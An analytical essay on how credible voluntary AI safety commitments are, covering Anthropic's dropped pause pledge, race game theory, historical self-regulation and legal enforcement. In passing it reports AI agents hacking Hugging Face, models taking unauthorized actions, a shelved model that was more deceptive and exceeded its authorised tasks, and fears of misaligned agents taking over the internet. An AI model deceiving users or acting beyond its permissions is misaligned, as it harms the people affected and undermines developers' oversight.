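Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment.

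The pledge had always been weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception that began as a provision for extreme emergencies. Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy to let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

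The company argued partly that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. But Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply even if it had no competitors. One was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

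Another reason is that no single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic might need at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund also report the argument that if declaring that a model has reached a threshold triggers a pause, the people who make that declaration have a reason to delay it.

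Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. It still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. It had also committed to stronger security against theft by states, but now recommends this to the whole industry instead. In place of the pause, the company promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models.

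Critics objected to the decision and to what it implied about the state of safety research. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft, told *TIME* he saw the change as a sign that Anthropic was putting its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). The *AI Safety Index* recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

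Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but later came to a mixed view. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a pledge to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but one that publishes a report admitting high risk and releases the model anyway probably won't provoke the same reaction. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. On balance, though, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not have kept, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

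They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The *AI Safety Index* found four months later that three others had retreated, but Anthropic can't have started all of it. Stelling and colleagues had reported weakened commitments two months before version 3.0 appeared, and several companies were by then measuring their risks relative to competitors.

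### Companies that held back without a pledge

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both weakened their pause pledges, paused some of their work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI committed to a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic stopped training in some environments after incidents of its own, so that it had time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which its models run. Both companies had recently endorsed an open letter asking for government help in building a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses, but the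 incidents seem enough to explain them.

OpenAI then went further and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

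No law required OpenAI to run those tests or to act on them. Sceptics of voluntary governance expect companies to avoid such costly behaviour. OpenAI's decision is also a counterexample to the idea that companies always release models when their rivals do, since Google and Anthropic were both releasing new models that autumn.

OpenAI's decision is limited evidence for several reasons. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so the company's commercial interest largely coincided with the public's. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company was also under political pressure at the time, since the White House Accord was signed the day after the news broke. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors mattered. The decision would be stronger evidence if the model had been profitable, safe for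 its users, and dangerous only to third parties.

### Testing and review by consent

Companies have also agreed to let outsiders examine their models, but the early record was poor. Four developers had agreed to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, but by April 2024 three of them had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 that let it test their models directly. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, only these two got the point for sharing information with government. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026, bringing the number of developers that had signed to five. Meta, which the *AI Safety Index*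 ranks fourth for safety, is not among them.

These agreements let the government examine a model but not block its release, so the company decides how to respond to any concerns. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. However, the government made its request after its June export order on two Claude models, so the request carried an implicit threat.

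The most informative case of outside checking so far is METR's review of a claim by Anthropic. In one of the Risk Reports that replaced its pause pledge, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) METR examined the argument and published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026.

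METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which will not remain true. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

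METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, with no way of knowing it. This matters for every assessment that relies on public documents, including Wang and colleagues' scores. Their method counts missing disclosures as failures, but it cannot correct for a company that publishes only the more favourable part of its evidence.

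Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to unflattering material, and the critic was able to publish its conclusions. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, which the company could narrow further. The company had already revised version 3.0 of the policy four times by 8 July 2026, according to its changelog.

### Which promises companies kept

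Companies have mostly kept promises to publish documents, especially when the document also helps sell the product or a summit set a deadline. Their record is much worse on promises to do work outsiders can't see, such as protecting model weights, although some companies may be doing this work without disclosing it. Cost explains only part of the difference. Paying outsiders to report faults costs these companies relatively little, though it does bring in bad news about their products, and half the White House signatories showed no sign of doing it for their AI systems.

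Promises to stop are a separate case, because companies changed them before anyone could test them. Four of the leading developers loosened their pause pledges as their models approached the thresholds, when the pledges would have begun to restrict them. OpenAI and Anthropic still stopped some work in 2026, when they faced a specific failure and could expect to resume within weeks, but they gave up the advance commitment. A government deciding whether to legislate, or a rival deciding whether to slow down, needs to know beforehand what a developer will do, and it cannot learn that from a decision the developer makes privately at the time.

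## When asking is enough

A request works when the behaviour's benefit to the company, b, is at least as large as its cost, c. Some behaviour pays for itself whatever competitors do, but some does so only if competitors do it too, because a developer loses far less from a few months' delay when its rivals are also waiting. A company may also agree to something unprofitable because it expects a law, or a refusal, if it says no. If none of these conditions holds, a government that asks is relying on the company's goodwill.

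### Behaviour that pays for itself

All 16 signatories of the White House commitments published what their models can do, which customers want to know anyway. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies can make more kinds of safety work good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account. Even if he is right, this approach can only work for practices that recruits can see, and companies' record on the White House commitments was worst for work that outsiders can't see.

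The American chemical industry is a better test, because researchers could compare companies that made a promise with companies that didn't. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body for American producers, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept codes of practice, including ones on pollution and accident prevention, but the association set no explicit penalty for ignoring them.

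King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic releases each plant had to report under federal law by the toxicity of each chemical, then compared the total with what would be expected from a plant of that size in that branch of the industry. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, tended to be dirtier than average. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

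Firms chose whether to join, so this comparison can't prove that the programme slowed its members down. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for that choice and still found that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable ones. But when the same two researchers studied accidents, they found that the programme appeared to cut them by more than two-thirds.

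The companies, the codes and the lack of penalties were the same in both studies. But an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If that explains the difference, asking AI companies should work best for failures that hurt the developer. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that deceived its users, fits that pattern.

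### Restraint that depends on rivals

Suppose two developers are competing to build a system worth 100. If both work carefully, they finish together and get 50 each. A developer that skips the safety work finishes in half the time, which doubles the system's value to it, and a careful rival then gets nothing. But with probability r, the system built without safety work fails so badly that its developer loses everything. If only one developer skips the safety work, it can expect (1 − r) × 200. If both skip it, each can expect (1 − r) × 100.

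With r at 60 percent, a developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Race** | 80 | 40 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each developer still gains by breaking its own.

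With r at 80 percent, the payoffs change:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Race** | 40 | 20 |

A developer now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but racing is still its best reply to a rival that races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both developers prefer joint restraint, and neither has a reason to race as long as it trusts the other to hold back.

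Voluntary restraint needs quite a lot of trust. A developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability q expects a payoff of 50q from being careful and 40q + 20(1 − q) from racing, so it holds back only if q is above two-thirds. More rivals make this harder. Suppose a developer faces the same payoffs but has five rivals, any of which could take the prize by racing, and thinks each is 90 percent likely to hold back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which is below two-thirds, so the developer races even though it would prefer that all six held back.

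Announcing good intentions may not help much either, as the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990. In the second table, a developer that has already decided to race gets 40 if its rival is careful and 20 if the rival isn't. It therefore wants its rival to believe that both will be careful, and it will promise to be careful whatever it plans to do. Rivals have better reason to trust a step that requires a sacrifice from the developer, or one that they can check.

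### Which game AI developers are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon need to slow but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. This view fits both tables, because in each a careful developer gets nothing against a rival that races. To tell the games apart, we need to know what a developer would do if it were certain that all the others had slowed down.

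Nobody has been in that position, so the evidence consists mostly of what people in the industry say. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't necessarily think greatly accelerating such research is right for the field as a whole. A developer in an assurance game would say this, but so would a developer in a prisoner's dilemma that hoped its rivals would stop.

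Developers also disagree about r, so they may not all be in the same game. If r is 40 percent, two racing developers get 60 each, more than the 50 they would each get by being careful. A developer that believes r is 40 percent doesn't want joint restraint, and if its rivals know that, they will race too.

These percentages are so high only because a developer in the example loses just the prize if it fails. Suppose a developer also counts a catastrophe as a loss of 600 to itself, whoever causes it. At a risk of only 20 percent, it then expects 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 600 = 40 from racing alone and 50 from joint restraint, so the game becomes an assurance game.

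The assurance game seems a fair description of a delay of a few weeks among companies whose leaders take the risk of catastrophe seriously. If the delay lasts several years, a holdout could build a much more valuable lead, and someone is likely to think the risk is small, so the prisoner's dilemma probably fits better.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists once got their colleagues to pause research simply by asking. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria.

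Berg and his colleagues could not punish anyone, yet nobody is known to have broken the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk.

The conditions were close to those of an assurance game. A biologist who waited would lose a discovery only if somebody else didn't wait, and few laboratories could do the experiments. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to publish to get credit, which would have exposed them. The pause was short and covered specific experiments. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

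Even so, the scientists relied on a little more than requests. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, an input holder in the terms used here, supplied other laboratories with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. He asked recipients to assure him that they would not use it for the risky experiments.

For the longer term, the government made following the rules a condition of funding. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grant recipients had to follow. Compliance was voluntary for companies that didn't take its money. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved recombinant DNA treatment on two patients abroad in 1980, the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

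An AI pause would have to withstand much stronger commercial competition. Breaches would also be harder to detect, because a developer can profit from a model it uses internally and never announces.

### Pledges with a penalty attached

The race in the tables is a simplified version of the model in Han and colleagues' *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In the full model, teams choose whether to take precautions at each stage of development, and over time they tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others. Han and colleagues asked whether a regulator should punish every team that skips precautions or only those that had promised to take them.

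They found that penalizing all unsafe work can backfire. When the risk is low, as with r at 40 percent, both teams do better by racing, so the penalty would only slow down something useful. When the risk is higher, both would gain from an enforced pledge.

The 60 percent table shows roughly how such a pledge works. Suppose the pledge binds each developer only if the other signs, and a developer that signs and then races is penalized. Breaking the pledge would bring a developer 80 instead of 50, so the penalty must be more than 30, or more than 60 if there is only an even chance of detection. Refusing to sign frees the rival to race too, which leaves both with 40. Both therefore sign and keep their word. With r at 40 percent, neither signs, because both prefer to race. In the model, such pledges led to good results for society at every level of risk in a short race.

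That result depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, a disaster destroys only the winnings of the team that caused it. If a real disaster would also kill bystanders, two teams may both prefer to race when everyone else would want them to stop. A scheme that lets them decline to sign would then protect nobody. The model also assumes that strategies spread by imitation, which fits a large population of teams better than a handful of companies that may run this race only once.

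Most importantly, the commitments in the model are voluntary only until someone signs, after which breaking them carries a penalty. Han and colleagues describe them as closer to law that a state enforces than to ordinary soft law. The White House and Seoul commitments had no such penalty, so the model gives little support to pledges of that kind. It gives more support to opt-in rules that bind companies once they agree.

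### A law in the background

In the third case, a company agrees to something unprofitable in order to avoid something worse. Segerson and Miceli (1998) set out the standard model in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a company a voluntary deal, and both know that if they don't agree, the legislature will impose a requirement with probability p. The company accepts if

cost of the deal ≤ p × cost of the law.

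Suppose a law would require a company to do ten weeks of safety testing before each release, at $5 million a week, for a total of $50 million. A voluntary arrangement involves less paperwork, so each week of testing costs only $4 million. If the chance of a law is 80 percent, the company expects to pay 0.8 × $50 million = $40 million without a deal, so it will accept up to ten weeks of voluntary testing. If the regulator cares only about weeks of testing, it should accept any offer above the 0.8 × 10 = 8 weeks it expects without a deal. They will settle between eight and ten weeks, depending on who bargains better.

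| Chance of a law | Least the regulator should accept | Most the company will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 5 weeks | 6.25 weeks |
| 20% | 2 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

A weak threat therefore leads to a weak deal. In the last row, it makes sense for the regulator to accept 2.25 weeks, because holding out would bring it only two on average. Both sides can truthfully call the agreement an improvement, although it achieves less than a quarter of what a law would. With a very strong threat, the deal can exceed the law. If p is 90 percent, the company will accept up to 11.25 weeks.

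The model assumes p is fixed, but a company can try to lower p by lobbying, and the deal may lower it if legislators decide the problem is solved. The model also leaves out free riding. A law would bind the whole industry, so each company would like its competitors to do enough voluntary work to prevent one.

American AI policy is at least consistent with the model. The threat of federal regulation weakened after President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, and leading developers later loosened their pledges to pause. They had other reasons, and the weaker threat may have played only a small part.

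### The nuclear operators' institute

A background threat seems to have worked much better for American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the heads of badly run plants have to face their peers.

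The institute worked in large part because the utilities were, in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of it, *Hostages of Each Other*. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulators against all of them, so each had a strong reason to care how the others ran their reactors. They also competed very little because most were regional monopolies, so they could share safety knowledge without losing customers.

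INPO's influence depended partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down reactors. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board blaming its senior management, and the company's top executives left in 1988. The industry's peer pressure had a much greater effect once the plant was closed and losing money.

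Safety did improve. In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s but none by 2010. The improvement can't all be attributed to INPO, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and there is no similar group of plants outside the institute to compare them with. Reliability was also profitable, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

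AI companies share some of the fear that kept the utilities cooperating. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. But AI companies compete for the same customers, and no federal regulator can close one of them the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom.

### The 2026 calls for joint restraint

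On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324. The signatories warned that AI development might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

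OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives, but only a small minority of staff signed. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are rough. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

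Many signatories added comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought that coordination would become possible once everyone in the companies, and in China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. He was describing an assurance game in which the players lack only assurance. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted any agreement to be enforceable and to stop countries that stayed out from gaining an advantage, as one would in a prisoner's dilemma.

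If Klingner is right, the statement itself did some good by raising q. But an employee gives up little by signing, and the people who decide when to release a model may not share the signatories' views. A company's endorsement is also the sort of announcement that Aumann distrusted, since a developer gains if its rivals slow down, whether or not it intends to slow down too.

A more concrete step followed in September, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it kept its commitments. He did not make this conditional on what rivals did. He treated common limits on the pace of progress as a separate step that companies would have to take together, and he thought some forms of it would need government support for legal reasons. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so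 a government can help a purely voluntary agreement by making it legal.

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) took up the idea of common limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposing that developers compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. (Researchers also use pretraining loss, which gives the same information on a different scale.) Each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

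Anthropic replied within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models and welcomed the search for shared measures. This exchange is better evidence of an assurance game than the staff statement, because each company gave its rival something valuable. Still, a company gives up far less by publishing a curve than by stopping development at a point on it.

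The measure also has serious gaps. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models later learn through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside perplexity, and the agreement would depend heavily on them. Companies also calculate perplexity on different data and split text into units in different ways, so they can't yet compare their numbers directly.

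Deciding who sets the limits is also difficult. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it. This objection is stronger against a cap on how fast everyone may improve, which preserves the leader's position, than against a fixed capability limit, which stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. A leading company that accepts a fixed limit is therefore giving up an advantage.

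The biologists of 1974 knew exactly which experiments they were putting off, and their pause ended within months. AI companies have yet to agree on what counts as crossing a limit, and they would be putting off something worth much more. Asking seems enough to secure a short joint delay after an alarming incident, especially among a few American companies that let evaluators in. Pachocki sees voluntary slowdowns only as an interim measure. He wants company policies to become widely mandated conditions for continued development, which auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

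### Trying rules voluntarily before law

Voluntary rules may be worth having even if everyone expects them to become law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford argues that legislators struggle to write good rules for poorly understood risks. As a warning, he cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews can delay clean-energy projects for years. If companies try out a practice first, legislators can see whether it works before making it compulsory. He gives the example of aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards became the basis of federal rules.

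A voluntary practice can also gain some legal force without a new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what others in its industry do. Once most developers test for a certain danger, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

California followed roughly this route, since its legislature based part of SB 53 on safety frameworks that companies had already written. Amodei now proposes the same route for stricter rules. He outlined legislation that includes audits and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards it. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, but still wants the leading companies to agree on shared limits before taking them to governments.

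But a trial can only test what companies are willing to try. Safety frameworks were a good candidate because several developers had already published one. Nobody can learn from a trial how a long industry-wide pause would work until the industry attempts one. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the research organisation GovAI, suggested that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should pause related work too. In a survey it cites, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This agreement doesn't show how companies would behave when called on to pause.

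Trials also take time. The biologists' letter of July 1974 led to binding conditions on NIH grants 23 months later. The first White House commitments came 26 months before California enacted SB 53. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents as misaligned as those that hacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. If he is even roughly right, a two-year trial would end too late. Wildeford raises the same objection to his own case. Airlines had decades to develop their standards and could learn from each crash, but after a large enough AI disaster there might be no chance to correct the rules.

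Legislators can avoid some of this delay by passing a law first and enforcing it later. The EU did this with its duties for general-purpose AI models, giving companies a year to try the code of practice before enforcement for new models was due to start. Companies knew during that year that penalties were coming, so the probability of regulation, p in Segerson and Miceli's model, was close to 1.

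## What makes a voluntary framework credible

A voluntary promise is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so goes against the company's interests. A good record is weak evidence of this if the company's past promises were all easy to keep. Sincerity isn't enough either, because the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds. A more useful question is what the company would lose by breaking the promise.

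### Giving others a hold over you

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim will gladly promise silence, but once free he has no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him or, if he has nothing to confess, do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper. The victim then has a reason to stay silent, so the kidnapper can safely let him go.

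Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is valuable to the corporation because nobody would lend money to a company they couldn't sue. As Schelling put it, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". If an AI company words a pledge so that nobody can hold it to the text, it keeps its freedom but gives other people little reason to rely on the pledge.

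Oliver Williamson, another economist, applied this idea to trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a manufacturer has to build a specialised plant to serve one buyer. Once the plant exists, the buyer could cancel and leave the manufacturer with equipment nobody else wants. The buyer can reassure the manufacturer by handing over what Williamson called a hostage, such as a deposit it forfeits if it cancels. A buyer that expects to cancel won't offer one, so the hostage also helps the manufacturer identify serious buyers.

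Whoever holds the hostage may be tempted to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the plainer one as a hostage, because her captor will be more willing to give her back. If an AI developer posted a bond that a rival would collect after a breach, the rival would have a reason to allege breaches. Making the bond payable to a charity would avoid most of that problem.

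### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

Take the earlier company for which a delay costs $50 million and brings $10 million. It has promised to delay any model that fails a certain test, and a model has now failed. If the company breaks its promise, it loses an amount L provided that outsiders can show what it did, which they can with probability d. But it could also rewrite the promise, at a cost M. It will choose the cheaper way out, so it keeps its word only if

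b + min(dL, M) ≥ c.

Outsiders can show a breach only if the wording is clear enough for people to agree that one occurred, someone outside management can see the evidence, and that person reports it. If each of these conditions has a 50 percent chance of holding, d is 12.5 percent. With L at $100 million, breaking the promise costs an expected $12.5 million, for a total of $22.5 million, so the company releases the model. If each condition has a 90 percent chance, d is about 73 percent and the expected cost of breaking the promise rises to $73 million. The company then keeps its word unless it can rewrite the promise for less than $40 million. If the bad publicity from a rewrite would cost only $5 million, the company will rewrite it.

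Several developers rewrote their pause pledges when those pledges began to restrict them. Clearer wording and better monitoring would not have prevented this, because they discourage developers from breaking a pledge but do nothing to stop them from changing it.

The other terms depend on competitors and governments. If rivals make the same promise, a company loses fewer customers by delaying, so c falls. A background threat of government action raises L, and it also raises M if officials would treat a weakened promise much like a broken one.

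### Promises with and without these features

A precise promise specifies when it applies and what the company must then do. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) did this for one commitment, to publish a safety framework by the next summit. By contrast, in the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to release model weights "only when intended". GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the announcement did not explain how a company should decide this. A company could therefore release the weights of any model without breaking its promise, provided the release was intentional.

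A precise commitment can do harm when the science behind it is poor. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, and an exact trigger based on a bad test would hold back safe models or let dangerous ones through. A company can still be precise about procedure, for example by promising to publish its test results a month before each release.

Outsiders can see whether a company has published something. Google had promised to report publicly on its models, and people soon noticed when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model and how the developer tested it. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites the episode as evidence against self-regulation, though Google did publish a card some weeks later. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is keeping the 2023 promise to guard model weights against insiders,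 so a company could have abandoned it years ago without their knowing.

A voluntary commitment is more credible when the company that made it doesn't control whoever checks it. The nuclear operators' institute sends its own teams to grade each plant, regardless of the owner's wishes. The Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, which reviews how the company applies its safety framework, is internal. Its members may be rigorous, but they work for the company whose product they might have to delay.

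A shop promises by contract to follow the card networks' security standard and can lose the ability to accept card payments if it stops. Google's 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons had no comparable protection, and the company dropped it in February 2025 by publishing a new version of its AI principles. The Seoul commitments fall in between, because companies promised to publicly explain any change in their approach. After the White House commitments, a 2023 article in Tech Policy Press urged companies and civil society to define and enforce consequences for firms that fell short of their own standards.

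Twenty companies from several continents made the Seoul promise, so no signatory was publishing a framework alone. Anthropic's original pledge to pause covered only Anthropic. The company later added an exception in case a less careful rival overtook it, which made the pledge less burdensome but also gave the company a way to avoid pausing.

The 2023 White House commitments show what the threat of regulation adds to a voluntary framework, because the threat faded while the text stayed the same. When the first seven companies signed, they expected regulation to follow, and the Federal Trade Commission had just opened an investigation into OpenAI (Tech Brew, 2023). After the change of president in 2025, companies had much less reason to fear that falling short would lead to a federal law.

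### Legal consequences of a voluntary promise

No law obliged the companies to make these promises, but making them can have legal consequences. Under American law, those consequences come mainly through customers, investors and contracts.

The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) lists an FTC inquiry into consumer chatbots and FTC actions against Air AI and DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". Both companies had made claims about what customers would get from a product. No frontier developer appears to have faced an FTC case for breaking a safety pledge.

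Privacy law suggests how such a case might go. In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled without a fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. The large penalty came only with the second breach, and an eight-year delay would be very long for a frontier model. Deception law also has little effect on a company that weakens a pledge openly, since the company has told its customers the truth about its new policy. In the formula, deception law raises L but barely changes M.

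The administration's interest in using the FTC is unclear. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would tackle misuse of AI, and left out the FTC. But Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that days later he put the FTC's chairman among the leaders of his AI task force.

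Securities law may matter more now that Anthropic has registered shares for public sale. People who buy shares under a registration statement can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law protects companies' forecasts in many settings, but not in an initial public offering. If a company said in its prospectus that it applied certain safeguards to every model and it didn't, investors who lost money could have a strong claim.

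A company can reduce this risk by writing vaguely, because courts often dismiss general statements of good intentions as sales talk. It can also warn investors, as Anthropic did when its prospectus mentioned possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Such frankness is welcome, but it makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were misled. So far, regulators have used these laws mainly against exaggerated claims about AI products. In March 2024, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, neither of them a frontier developer, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

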